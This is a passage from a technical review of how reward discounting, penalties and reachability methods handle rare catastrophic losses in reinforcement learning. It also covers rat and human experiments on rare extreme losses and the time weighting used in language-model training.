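If a sufficient penalty is hard to calculate, a designer might choose a very large one, but this can slow learning. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty from 0 to 5 in a small grid with lava, small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones made learning slower. Thomas and colleagues found the same trade-off when they set the penalty C by hand.

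Large penalties for catastrophes can disrupt training because many algorithms minimise squared errors. An unexpected loss of 10,000 contributes a hundred million times as much to the total as an error of 1, and a single such example can disturb a neural network's estimates for many unrelated states. Clipping rewards, as in the Atari experiments, prevents this but also removes the difference between a catastrophe and a minor loss.

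A large penalty can also make the finished policy too cautious. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) gave agents paths to follow that deliberately left the permitted area. The agents controlled a simple vehicle in a lane in one task and a quadrotor flying a loop under a ceiling in the other. The researchers trained each method ten times and tested every agent on 1,000 episodes. The table gives the typical error in following the path.

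| Method | Safe episodes, vehicle | Sideways error | Safe episodes, quadrotor | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Yun and colleagues' method | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The high penalty nearly eliminated violations but doubled the vehicle's error. Even after 10,000 safe episodes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.03 per cent, so the table alone cannot show that an agent avoids very rare disasters.

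Yun and colleagues' own method relies on a backup policy, rather than a penalty, for safety. The agent first learns this policy, which returns the system to a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. During training and use, a final layer replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that leaves the backup available. Discounting affects how quickly the backup policy learns to return, and therefore how much freedom the agent has, but the safety guarantee does not depend on discounting.

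The guarantee requires a known, deterministic model and a starting state from which the backup works. When Yun and colleagues removed the final layer after training the quadrotor, no episodes were safe. The agent had learned to perform well within the layer's limits but not to avoid danger without it.

### Moving the penalty earlier

A designer can also shorten the delay by penalising states that come before a catastrophe. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) does this with a second neural network, the danger model, which learns to recognise states that soon lead to catastrophe.

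The main aim was to stop agents from forgetting the dangers they had learned to avoid. A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates the value of each action with a neural network and learns from a store of recent experiences. Once the agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, newer experiences replace the examples of it in the store. Further training can then change the network's estimates until the agent tries the dangerous action again. A larger penalty doesn't prevent this once the store contains no examples of the catastrophe.

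When a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm labels the states in the last few steps before it as dangerous and stores them permanently. The number of steps is called the fear radius. Earlier states go into a separate store of safe examples. The danger model trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states and gives each state a score between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies this score by a constant called the fear factor and subtracts the result from its estimate of the value of the action that led to the state.

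Training the classifier on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states makes its score much higher than the true probability of catastrophe. Suppose one state in a thousand lies within the fear radius of a catastrophe. A perfect classifier would then give a state with a one per cent chance of catastrophe a score of 0.91. This helps the agent notice rare dangers, but the penalty is no longer proportional to the risk.

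The fear radius also has to match the delay between an action and the catastrophe it causes. If an action makes a catastrophe unavoidable 100 steps later, a radius of 5 brings the penalty forward by only five steps, which raises its weight at γ = 0.99 from 0.37 to 0.38. A radius of 100 would penalise the action almost at once, but would also label many harmless states as dangerous.

Lipton and colleagues saw this problem in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. In the failed runs, the model predicted danger only in the last five moves, too late to recover. They therefore used a radius of 20, and the agents did far better than ordinary DQNs.

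In another test, the agent earned more reward the higher it climbed a hill, but it could fall off the edge. Ordinary DQNs kept falling off occasionally. With a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, all the agents stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying catastrophes more often, without the danger model, did not help.

The results on three Atari games were less clear. The agents scored higher in all three, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to trade lives for points. The fear factor was only 0.5 in these games, so the penalty may have been too small to prevent this.

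Their first theorem bounds the reward lost by using the method, but not the number of catastrophes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best original policy is in a danger state with probability at most ε, the agent loses at most ε times the fear factor in average reward per step. At ε = 0.01, this maximum loss is 0.005 for a fear factor of 0.5 and 0.4 for a factor of 40.

A second theorem considers whether an agent with an imperfect danger model should plan with a lower discount factor, γ_plan. Let w = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_plan), and let E stand for the error from the danger model, which shrinks as the agent collects data. Apart from constants, the bound on lost reward is

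w × E + (1 − w).

This bound is a weighted average of E and 1, and 1 is the most an agent can lose when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Shortening the horizon therefore improves the bound only if E is above 1, in which case the bound is uninformative anyway. Lipton and colleagues similarly conclude in their appendix that γ_plan = γ is the best choice if the error term is below 1. Their analysis gives little reason to shorten the horizon, and doing so would also reduce the weight of late losses.

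### Scoring a run by its worst moment

All these penalties are part of a sum, so enough ordinary reward can still outweigh them. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control engineering, instead scores a run by its worst moment. Let m(s) be a danger level that is positive in unsafe states and negative in safe ones. It could be the smallest safe distance from an obstacle minus the actual distance. The safety value is the highest danger level the agent will ever meet if it acts to keep that level low:

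V(s) = max{m(s), min over actions of V(next state)}.

If V is at most 0 in a state, the agent can stay safe forever from there. A violation counts in full no matter how late it happens, and no reward earned before or after can compensate for it.

This equation is hard to learn from because it can have many solutions. Suppose an agent stays in a safe state with m = −1 for ever. The equation becomes V = max{−1, V}, which is true for every V from −1 upwards. If the agent starts with an estimate of 5, no update will correct it.

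Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, review two discounted versions that solve this problem. The one that Fisac and colleagues proposed in 2019 is

V(s) = (1 − γ)m(s) + γ max{m(s), min over actions of V(next state)}.

Like the ordinary Bellman equation, this equation has a single solution for any γ below 1. In the safe state above, the estimate now moves from 5 towards −1. γ acts as the probability that the run continues, and if the run ends, the score is the current danger level.

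But discounting also hides late dangers. Suppose a crash is certain to happen in j steps, and the danger level is −1 until then and 1 from then on. The discounted value is 2γ^j − 1, which is positive only if γ^j is above one half.

| Discount factor γ | Updates before an estimate of 5 falls below 0 in the safe state | Longest warning of a certain crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 6 steps |
| 0.99 | 179 | 68 steps |
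| 0.999 | 1,791 | 692 steps |

This is why designers often begin training with a low γ and raise it towards 1. A low γ corrects errors quickly, but training recovers the true worst moment only in the limit as γ approaches 1. At any lower γ, a more severe crash gives an earlier warning. At γ = 0.99, raising a crash's danger level from 1 to 99 would extend the warning from 68 steps to 458, so the designer again has to compensate for delay by making crashes count as more severe.

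Random outcomes create a different problem. If the next state's safety value is −1 with probability 0.99 and 50 with probability 0.01, the average is −0.49, so an agent that averages over next states classifies the action as safe. Averaging makes the worst-moment objective risk-neutral about this gamble, which is the one from the first section with the signs reversed.

Ganai and colleagues describe a solution that sets the danger level to 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. The undiscounted value is then the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and averaging is correct. The designer must still decide how high a probability the agent may accept in return for reward.

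### Tests of worst-moment methods in 2026

In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) try to keep learning stable without making warnings less accurate. Their method looks ahead a random number of steps n, averaging 1/(1 − λ), instead of just one, and records the highest danger level along the way. With probability δ^n, it also includes the learned value of the state reached after those n steps. Any δ below 1 keeps the updates stable, and the learned value approaches the true highest danger level as λ approaches 1.

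The main tests used λ = 0.99, which gives an average look-ahead of 100 steps, and the best δ was also 0.99. With these settings, a danger j steps away has a weight of 0.99^j × (1 + 0.01j). This is 0.73 at 100 steps, twice the weight under ordinary discounting with γ = 0.99, but only 0.0005 at 1,000 steps.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with the discounted equation on a humanoid robot, first in simulation and then in reality. They raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. "Warning time" is the warning the method gave, as a share of the longest possible warning, and "missed danger" is the share of doomed states it classified as safe.

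| Task | Warning time, λ-Reachability | Warning time, discounted equation | Missed danger, λ-Reachability | Missed danger, discounted equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 99.98% | 22% | 0.2% | 49% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 98% | 22% | 6% | 60% |
| Simulation, collisions | 99% | 23% | 6% | 60% |
| Real robot, flat ground | 81% | 62% | 20% | 45% |
| Real robot, collisions | 74% | 14% | 31% | 72% |

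The longer look-ahead seems to explain most of the difference. When Chen and colleagues reduced δ to 0.5 but kept the long look-ahead, the warning time on simulated flat ground was still 82 per cent. It was 26 per cent with a look-ahead of one step and δ at 0.99, because each update passes information about a danger back by only one step. On the real robot on flat ground, however, an average look-ahead of two steps gave slightly longer warnings than one of 100 steps. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make the distant future harder to predict.

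These tests measured how well the method predicts failures of a fixed policy. They did not train a safer policy.

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine rewards with the worst moment in one value. They reverse the sign, so that a positive margin M means safety. The value of an action is

(1 − γ) × min{r, M} + γ × min{r + expected value of the next state, S},

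where S is the worst-moment safety value of the agent's own policy. S acts as a ceiling. If an action leads to a violation and S is sufficiently negative, no future reward can make the action attractive.

The ceiling must not limit the value of safe actions, so the designer multiplies the safety margin by a large factor K. A sufficient value is

K = (2 − γ)r_max/((1 − γ)σ),

where σ is the smallest safety value, before scaling, that a safe policy can have. With r_max = 1 and σ = 0.1, K is about 1,000 at γ = 0.99 and 10,000 at γ = 0.999. A more patient agent therefore needs a larger safety scale, and Rao and colleagues warn that large scales can make learning unstable.

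They prove that a learner with a finite table of states approaches the best safe policy, provided its estimates get close enough to values that produce safe behaviour. They also assume that every action that risks leaving the safe region gets a clearly negative safety score. That score averages over random next states, so an action with a small chance of disaster may not meet this condition, as in the gamble above. The guarantee no longer holds when a neural network replaces the table.

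In tests on 11 simulated robot tasks, with an opponent disturbing the robot, the method's highest average safety cost was 0.03 per episode. Methods that limit the average cost were much less consistent, and one reached 153 on a single task. A separate safety filter also kept costs low, at 0.35 or less, but usually earned less reward. The tests ran only 1,500 episodes per task, so they cannot rule out failure rates below about 0.2 per cent.

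### A slower discount for losses

A designer could give losses their own discount factor, closer to 1 than the one for rewards. Pitis proved that adding the two discounted sums can make an agent abandon its plans. The designer can instead estimate the two sums separately and use the loss estimate to rule out actions.

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, use this design for agents that must adapt to new tasks. Their safety value is the probability that the agent stays safe until the process ends, given that the process continues at each step with probability γ_h. They prove that this value approaches the probability of staying safe for ever as γ_h approaches 1. If a proposed action's safety value is too low, a separate safety policy chooses the action instead.

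An action certain to cause a failure after D steps has a safety value of 1 − γ_h^D. For a delay of 100 steps, this value is 0.63 at γ_h = 0.99 but only 0.10 at γ_h = 0.999. The higher γ_h therefore gives a late failure much more weight without changing how the agent discounts rewards.

Raising γ_h helps less when failures are rare. If the chance of failure is one in a thousand, the safety value is 0.9996 at γ_h = 0.99 and 0.9991 at γ_h = 0.999. A rule that vetoes actions with safety values below 0.99 would allow the action in both cases. A stricter threshold would need a neural network to estimate the safety value to within a few parts in ten thousand.

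The veto also evaluates each action as though the safety policy will take over at the next step, so it can allow a small risk repeatedly. If the threshold is 0.99 and each action adds a 0.5 per cent chance of failure, every action may pass, yet the chance of surviving 1,000 of them is 0.7 per cent. To control the total risk, the designer has to estimate the risk of the policy the agent actually follows, or give the agent a limited amount of risk for the whole run.

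In two tests with a simulated running robot, Li and colleagues' agent kept violations of a speed limit close to zero and still earned competitive returns. They trained each method three times. They did not report or vary γ_h, so the tests do not show whether discounting losses more slowly improved safety.

Other researchers have discounted danger faster. Thomas and colleagues tried safety discount factors of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 when tuning the competing methods in their experiments, and 0.5 and 0.6 worked best. At 0.6, a failure ten steps away is weighted at 0.006. Such a low factor may have made learning easier in tasks where a robot falls soon after its mistake, but it would be useless against a loss that comes 1,000 steps later.

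Longer horizons greatly improved warnings in simulation in Chen and colleagues' experiments, which are the closest evidence for looking further ahead. The benefit depended on how predictable the future was. A direct test would keep the discount for rewards fixed, vary the discount for losses, and count failures at several known delays.

### Learning from penalties that rarely occur

Even a penalty of the right size has no effect until the agent encounters it or learns about it in some other way. The danger model of Lipton and colleagues has no dangerous examples to learn from before the first catastrophe, so it can prevent later catastrophes but not the first. Making the penalty 100 times larger does not add any examples.

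Thomas and colleagues avoid some of this problem by having the designer name the unsafe states in advance. The agent learns a model of its environment, uses it to simulate short sequences of future steps, and applies the penalty to any that end in an unsafe state, so it can learn from a crash that has never happened. This works only if the model predicts the crash, and small errors accumulate as the simulated sequence gets longer. They therefore used only ten steps, which would miss a failure that takes longer to develop.

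A designer with a simulator can instead make the rare event more common. Suppose a risky action causes a loss with probability 0.001, and the simulator raises this to 0.1. To keep the average correct, the designer weights each run with a loss by 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 and each run without one by 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. In 1,000 risky actions, the agent then sees about 100 losses instead of one, and the typical error in the estimated expected loss falls from 100 per cent to about 9 per cent. The designer must know which event to make more common and how likely it really is.

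Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, offers a way to estimate disasters larger than any in the data. Under fairly general conditions, losses above a high threshold u approximately follow a standard curve:

P(loss > x) = P(loss > u) × [1 + ξ(x − u)/s]^(−1/ξ).

The scale s describes how far losses typically exceed the threshold, and the shape ξ describes how slowly very large losses become rarer. A designer can fit both to an agent's worst returns and use the fitted curve to estimate the part of the distribution with few or no examples. The agent can then act on a risk measure, such as CVaR, calculated from that curve.

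The result depends strongly on the shape ξ. Suppose one run in a hundred loses more than 10, and s is 5. The chance of losing more than 100 is then about 5 in a million if ξ = 0.2 and about 52 in a million if ξ = 0.4. A few dozen large losses are rarely enough to tell these shapes apart, so the estimated penalty could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The curve also assumes that the largest losses have the same causes as the smaller ones. A robot's minor bumps may help predict more serious collisions, but they contain no information about a battery fire or any other catastrophe that nobody foresaw.

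## Experiments with animals and people

Animals and people also have to learn about rare losses from a few examples. In one study, most rats almost completely avoided a rare, extreme loss, while people in similar tasks often accepted one.

### Rats and a rare long time-out

The *eLife* study *Specific Sensitivity to Rare and Extreme Events* put 20 rats through 41 twenty-minute test sessions in a box with four holes. A rat that poked its nose into a hole received either sugar pellets or a time-out, during which no hole worked. Time-outs served as losses because a rat could earn nothing while it waited. Each hole combined one of two schedules for gains with one of two schedules for time-outs.

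| Schedule | 50% of cases | 40% | 10% | Rare extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped gains | 2 pellets | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Open-ended gains | 1 pellet | 3 | 12 | 80 |
| Capped time-outs | 6 seconds | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Open-ended time-outs | 3 seconds | 9 | 36 | 240 |

The extreme outcomes made up less than 0.5% of what any rat experienced. Without them, the open-ended time-outs average 8.7 seconds and the capped ones 9.3, so a rat that accepts capped time-outs to avoid the 240-second one waits an average of 0.6 seconds longer each time. Doing so saves time overall if more than about one in 375 open-ended time-outs lasts 240 seconds, or roughly one every six sessions.

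Thirteen rats strongly avoided the holes that could bring the 240-second time-out, about half of them in more than 90 per cent of their choices. They were less consistent about seeking the 80 pellets. Five others mixed their choices without favouring either goal. After a rat received the long time-out, it avoided those holes slightly more in its next ten choices, but an 80-pellet win made no clear difference.

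This avoidance may not be risk aversion. A risk-neutral rat that knew the true frequencies would also have chosen the capped time-outs, because the experimenters arranged the outcomes to make that choice better on average once the extreme time-outs were included.

The loss is a wait, so its size depends on how the rat discounts. Suppose a rat cares only about the next pellet and discounts it hyperbolically, with k = 0.1 per second. A 36-second wait then removes 78 per cent of the pellet's value and a 240-second wait removes 96 per cent, so the extreme time-out is not much worse. Such a rat would prefer the open-ended time-outs unless about 19 per cent of them were extreme. If the 13 rats discounted that steeply, they must have valued later pellets too, or avoided those holes for some other reason.

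The study also fitted learning models to each rat's choices. A standard Q-learning model keeps a running average of the gains and of the losses from each hole. The extended model adds two fixed terms:

value of a hole = λ₁Q_gain + λ₂Q_loss + w_gain (if it can give 80 pellets) + w_loss (if it can bring 240 seconds).

Versions with these extra weights fitted best for 17 of the 20 rats. For 11 of the 13 avoiders, the best version left extreme outcomes out of the running averages. An old loss fades from a running average, but w_loss counts against the hole by the same amount however long ago the rat last met the long time-out.

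One reviewer objected that the label might have nothing to do with rare events. It doesn't depend on how often the extreme time-out occurred, so it could reflect any dislike of the two holes. Those holes also led to the 36-second time-out, which was fairly common. Even without the extreme outcome, the open-ended time-outs have a standard deviation of 9.5 seconds, against 3.4 for the capped ones, so a rat that disliked variable waits would behave in the same way.

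The placement of the options is at least as serious a problem. The experimenters put the two options with capped time-outs in the two holes that each rat already preferred, rather than assigning holes at random. The avoiders went on to choose these two options. The researchers reply that half of the rats changed more than about 29 per cent of their choices between training and the final sessions. This shows that the rats responded to something besides location, but it doesn't show how much of the avoidance came from location.

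Four rats experienced the long time-out only once in the final sessions, although every rat had experienced it at least four times in training. Some of the avoidance may therefore have occurred because rats sampled an option too little after a bad experience. The researchers also report preliminary results in which people showed similar patterns in a version without the intermediate outcomes. A cleaner test with rats would assign the holes at random and compare two groups, one of which never received the 240-second time-out.

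### People and a rare disaster

In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020) had 246 people choose repeatedly among three buttons without knowing the odds. A moderately risky button paid 2 points minus a "tax", but had a 3 per cent chance of an "accident" that lost 20 points. The riskiest button paid 1.5 points with no tax, but had a 6 per cent chance of the same accident. In the second experiment, the safe button paid either 0.6 or 1.35 points for certain. After each choice, people saw what all three buttons would have paid.

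The tax works like a penalty that a designer puts on one dangerous action while overlooking a worse one. The table shows the results for choices 26 to 100 of the second experiment. The "full-data" learner always picks the button with the best average so far.

| Safe payment | Tax | People choosing the riskiest button | Full-data learner choosing it | People's accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
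| 0.6 | 0.4 | 10% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 49% | 18% | 3.6% |
| 1.35 | 0.4 | 4% | 0% | 1.9% |
| 1.35 | 0.8 | 33% | 4% | 2.3% |

The riskiest button is worth only 0.21 on average. But with the higher tax, the moderate button usually pays 1.2, and the riskiest button becomes the one that usually pays the most. Many people switched to it, and accidents increased.

Yakobi and colleagues attribute this to reliance on small samples. In the simplest version, a person recalls a few past trials at random and picks the option with the best average in those trials. With a sample of five, there is a 0.94⁵ = 73 per cent chance that it contains no accident, in which case the riskiest button looks better than a certain 1.35. With a sample of 20, the chance of seeing no accident falls to 29 per cent.

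Under this account, making the disaster worse does not reduce risk-taking. A loss of 2,000 is missing from the sample as often as a loss of 20, so the person with a sample of five still picks the riskiest button 73 per cent of the time.

*Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation* (Spektor and Wulff, 2021) reanalysed the same choices with a different model, a running average with a constant learning rate α. Spektor and Wulff estimated α for each person, and the estimates fell into two clusters. About 64 per cent of people had a rate of at most 0.15, so old outcomes still counted. Another 32 per cent, whom Spektor and Wulff call myopic, had a rate of at least 0.85, so only the last one or two outcomes mattered.

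On the trial after an accident, the myopic group's odds of choosing the safe button were 2.6 times as high, but the effect was gone one trial later. The other group was still more cautious than usual three trials after an accident. In the taxed conditions, the myopic group averaged 3.08 accidents and the other group averaged 1.82.

In this model, a larger loss prolongs caution, but not by much. Suppose a person with α = 0.1 values the riskiest button at 1.5 when an accident happens. After a loss of 20, the estimate takes 26 good outcomes to rise above 1.35 again, compared with 69 after a loss of 2,000. At α = 1, one good outcome is enough after either loss.

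The existence of a separate myopic group is disputed. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, gave the random-sampling and running-average models the same rule for random errors and used each to predict a person's choices in one condition from that person's choices in the others. The random-sampling model predicted better for 157 of the 246 people. People typically chose a button 16 percentage points more often just after it had paid best, whereas the running-average model predicted a difference of 41 points. People did not divide into two groups on this measure.

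Part of the disagreement may come from habit. People repeated their previous choice about 80 per cent of the time, and neither model includes this tendency. In simulations, Erev and colleagues found that ignoring it distorted the running-average model's estimates much more than the sampling model's. People did make reckless choices, but those choices do not establish that a third of people forget disasters almost at once.

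### Does an extreme loss get extra weight?

In both the rat and the human tasks, the rare loss was also the worst outcome. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023) separated rarity from extremity in an experiment with 250 people. One group chose between a certain loss of 4 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 40, the worst outcome in their session. They took the gamble 79 per cent of the time, although both options had the same average loss.

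The other group chose between a certain gain of 36 and a gamble that paid 40 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. The rare 0 was not extreme compared with the other outcomes in their session, and they took the gamble 91 per cent of the time. People therefore gave rare outcomes somewhat more weight when those outcomes were also extreme, but still too little. A model that samples three past outcomes reproduced the general pattern, and it matched people's choices more closely when it was slightly more likely to sample extreme outcomes.

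Memory may explain why extreme outcomes get extra weight. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* notes that people remember emotionally powerful events more strongly, so a car accident comes to mind more easily than any one of thousands of safe drives home. Guo, Simonsen and colleagues (2025), in *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays*, report that the extra weight persists over time, which a simple average that counts older outcomes less would not predict. In *Reward context determines risky choice in pigeons and humans*, both pigeons and humans avoided risk when rewards were low and tended to seek it when rewards were high, as expected if they gave too much weight to the smallest and largest rewards.

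*Extreme Outcomes Accentuate Overweighting of Low Probabilities and Underweighting of High Probabilities* (Elston, Leuthold and colleagues, 2024) reports that people overweighted rare outcomes, rather than neglecting them, in choices based on experience. So the contrast between the rats and the people in Yakobi and colleagues' experiments probably doesn't reflect a difference between species. The rats made thousands of choices and experienced every extreme outcome in training, while people had 100 trials per condition. The rats' worst time-out was also 80 times their shortest, whereas people lost about 13 times the riskiest button's usual payoff in the accident. Some of the rats' caution may also have been a preference for certain holes.

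### Discounting gains more than losses

In these experiments every loss came straight after the choice, so only the weights on past outcomes mattered. Other experiments measure how people weight future losses. In *The sign effect in temporal discounting does not require the hippocampus*, Patt, Strang and Verfaellie (2024) asked people to choose between gaining some amount now and gaining $100 later, and separately between losing some amount now and losing $100 later. People usually discount losses less than gains, which psychologists call the sign effect.

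The leading explanation for the sign effect is dread. Waiting for something bad is unpleasant, which offsets the wish to postpone it, while waiting for something good is both pleasant and frustrating. Some people even prefer to lose more now to get it over with, so Patt and colleagues let participants choose immediate losses of up to $150. They found that the sign effect was about as large in six people with amnesia, who have great difficulty imagining future events in detail, as in 14 healthy people.

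*The Sign Effect in Past and Future Discounting* compared how people discount past and future events in six studies with 1,077 participants. People discounted gains more than losses for both, but the difference was larger for future events. This difference was related to the emotions people felt while anticipating or remembering the events. The studies ruled out several other explanations, including loss aversion, uncertainty and the curvature of people's utility functions.

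If losses have their own discount function d_loss, an agent accepts an immediate gain g with a delayed risk only if

g > p · L · d_loss(D).

The earlier example had a gain of 1 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss 100 steps later. If the agent discounts losses at k = 0.002 instead of 0.01, the smallest loss that deters it falls from 2,000 to 1,200. A person who would rather lose $105 now than $100 later has a d_loss above 1 at that delay, so the smallest loss that deters them would be below the 1,000 that applies without discounting.

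Discounting gains and losses at different rates also affects risk-taking when the gain and the loss arrive together. With gains discounted at k = 0.01 and losses at k = 0.002, a risk-neutral agent refuses the gamble from the first section when it is more than 162 steps away, but accepts it when it is closer. Separate discount factors for gains and catastrophes produced the same kind of reversal.

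The results for past events are weaker evidence about learning, because they measure how good or bad an event seems in retrospect, not how much it changes a person's estimate of the odds. Someone can feel strongly about an old accident but ignore it when judging whether the road is safe.

### Caution that looks like slow learning

Estimates of learning rates from behaviour can also be wrong because they ignore risk aversion. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, reanalysed the choices of 792 people in the two-step task, a common test of planning. In each of 200 trials, a person first chose between two pictures. Each picture led to one of two states with probability 0.7 and to the other with probability 0.3. The person then chose between two options in that state and sometimes received a reward. The chances of reward drifted slowly, so people were always uncertain about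 options they had not tried recently.

The usual models assume people compare average values. Gagne and Dayan compared such a model with one in which people judge each option by its CVaR, the average of the worst fraction q of its plausible values. The CVaR model fitted 40.2 per cent of people better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, and many of them had a q below 0.2. For these people, fitting the CVaR model gave higher estimates of learning rates and lower estimates of the tendency to repeat choices than fitting the usual model did.

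Suppose a familiar option has an estimated value of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an untried one has an estimated value of 0.5 but much more uncertainty. At q = 0.1, the familiar option has a CVaR of about 0.27 and the untried one a CVaR of about 0, so a cautious person stays with the familiar option even though its average is lower. An observer who assumes that people compare averages would think this person is slow to learn from recent failures or stuck in a habit.

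Gagne and Dayan confirmed this with simulated agents that had no habit of repeating choices. After the same run of failures, a risk-neutral agent abandoned its option on trial 10, while cautious agents with q of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 did so on trials 11, 12 and 13. When they fitted a risk-neutral model to the cautious agents' choices, the estimated learning rates were too low and the fit falsely indicated a habit of repeating choices. The real participants, however, still showed some tendency to repeat choices even after the model allowed for caution.

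The average improvement in fit was small. The worst outcome in the task was no reward, and the caution reflected uncertainty about the odds as well as chance, so the results do not measure how people respond to a known risk of disaster.

In a companion paper, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), Gagne and Dayan show that risk aversion can look like impatience too. Suppose a reward is some steps away and the process has a 5 per cent chance of ending at each step. An agent applies CVaR over the worst tenth of cases at every step. Half of that worst tenth consists of endings, so the agent halves the reward's value for each step of delay. In general, when q exceeds the hazard rate, a true discount factor γ that stands for survival becomes

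γ′ = 1 − (1 − γ)/q,

which is 0.5 here instead of 0.95.

If a loss lies ahead instead, the agent avoids it when the process ends first, so the worst tenth of cases contains only those in which the process continues. The agent therefore does not discount losses at all, although it discounts gains steeply. This looks like an extreme sign effect, but the agent does not have separate discount functions for gains and losses. An experimenter could distinguish it from a truly impatient agent by removing the chance that the process ends. Only the impatient agent would then still discount gains.

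### From these learners to artificial ones

The models fitted to rats and people learn by the same kinds of update as simple artificial agents. The experiments therefore show that an observer can also mistake forgetting or reliance on few examples for an attitude to risk. The designer of an artificial agent knows its discount factor and learning rate, but cannot tell from them how much weight the trained network gives to a loss it rarely encountered.

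The size of the effects in humans or animals is not a reliable guide to their size in software. A program can store every outcome and replay the rare ones as often as its designer likes, so it need not rely on a small sample. It also has no equivalent of dread unless its training produces a similar weighting. The danger label in the rat model is a reasonable idea for an artificial learner, but its fit to rat behavior doesn't show that it makes a program safer.

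The losses were also mild and fairly frequent compared with a catastrophe. At Yakobi and colleagues' exchange rate of 1,000 points to the dollar, an accident cost a person two cents. If the chance of an accident is 6 per cent per trial, 99.8 per cent of people would have at least one in 100 trials. No loss ended a person's participation, and no experiment combined a rare loss with a long delay, so none tests the acceptance rule directly.

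Artificial agents make some of the missing controls easy. A researcher can train thousands of copies of an agent on the rats' four options, assign the holes at random, and then remove only the 240-second time-out from half of the runs. Any difference in avoidance between the two groups would come from the extreme loss, not from the milder losses or the hole's location.

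## Application to advanced AI systems and its limits

The most capable AI systems are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, so they also have to choose how to weight rewards over time, and most do not discount later rewards.

### How language-model training weights time

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1. Each token is a step, and the model often receives a single reward at the end, such as a score for a correct answer. Every response ends, so the return stays finite without discounting. A γ below 1 would make a long correct answer worth less than a short correct one. At γ = 0.999, a reward after 10,000 tokens would have a weight of about 0.00005.

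Even at γ = 1, the learning algorithm can introduce a time weight. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a second network to predict the reward, and each prediction error changes the credit given to earlier tokens. PPO multiplies that change by a parameter λ once for every token in between. At λ = 0.95, a prediction error at the end directly changes the credit of a token 100 steps earlier by only 0.6 per cent of the error's size. The rest of the change reaches that token only after the second network has learned to predict the outcome.

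*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that PPO with λ = 0.95 did considerably worse on mathematics problems than Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question and needs no second network. Raising λ to 1 nearly closed the gap. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) reports that the choice of γ made little difference in classical control tasks, where its standard settings were γ = 0.99 for PPO and γ = 1 for GRPO.

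Agents that work over many turns, for example by calling a tool and reading the result, can discount per turn instead of per token. *EPO* (2025) trains agents on simulated household and science tasks with γ = 1 and a reward only at the last turn. *GEM* (2025) trained a small model to find a number between 1 and 50 by guessing and being told whether the number was higher or lower. Lower values of γ led the model to use fewer turns, close to the roughly 5.6 turns the best strategy needs.

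On harder tasks, the same pressure hurts performance. *ProCredit* (2026) tested GiGPO, an earlier method that uses γ = 0.95, and found that it scored higher without discounting on models with 9 and 35 billion parameters. Discounting gave the most credit to the shortest successful run, so the model learned to leave out steps that medium and hard tasks require. *ProCredit* calls this a "length tax". *GROW* (2026), which trains agents that act on what they see in open-ended worlds, also found that setting γ too low hurt performance on long tasks.

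Discounting also discourages safety checks, because they delay reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a job and 0 for failing, and spending two extra turns checking a backup would prevent every failure. At γ = 0.95, the delay reduces the discounted value of success to 0.9025, so the agent skips the check unless the chance of failure exceeds 9.75 per cent. A penalty of 9 for failure lowers that threshold to about 1 per cent. Without discounting (γ = 1), the agent checks whenever failure is possible.

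Without discounting, losses during the run get full weight and losses after the final score get none. These weights are time-consistent, but if a coding agent's bug crashes a hospital's computers a month after the agent has finished, the crash doesn't affect its score. Raising γ can't help, because γ is already 1. To account for such losses, the designer would need a longer run or a grader that predicts later damage.

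None of these experiments included a rare, severe loss. Nobody appears to have published a test of time weights as a penalty on catastrophes in language models.

### Measured attitudes to risk and time

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve fully trained models to choose among investments based on their expected returns and standard deviations, answering with a single token. For example, a model might choose between an expected return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 and an expected return of 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20. All twelve models were risk-averse, to different degrees. Reordering the options, or adding a third that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original options.

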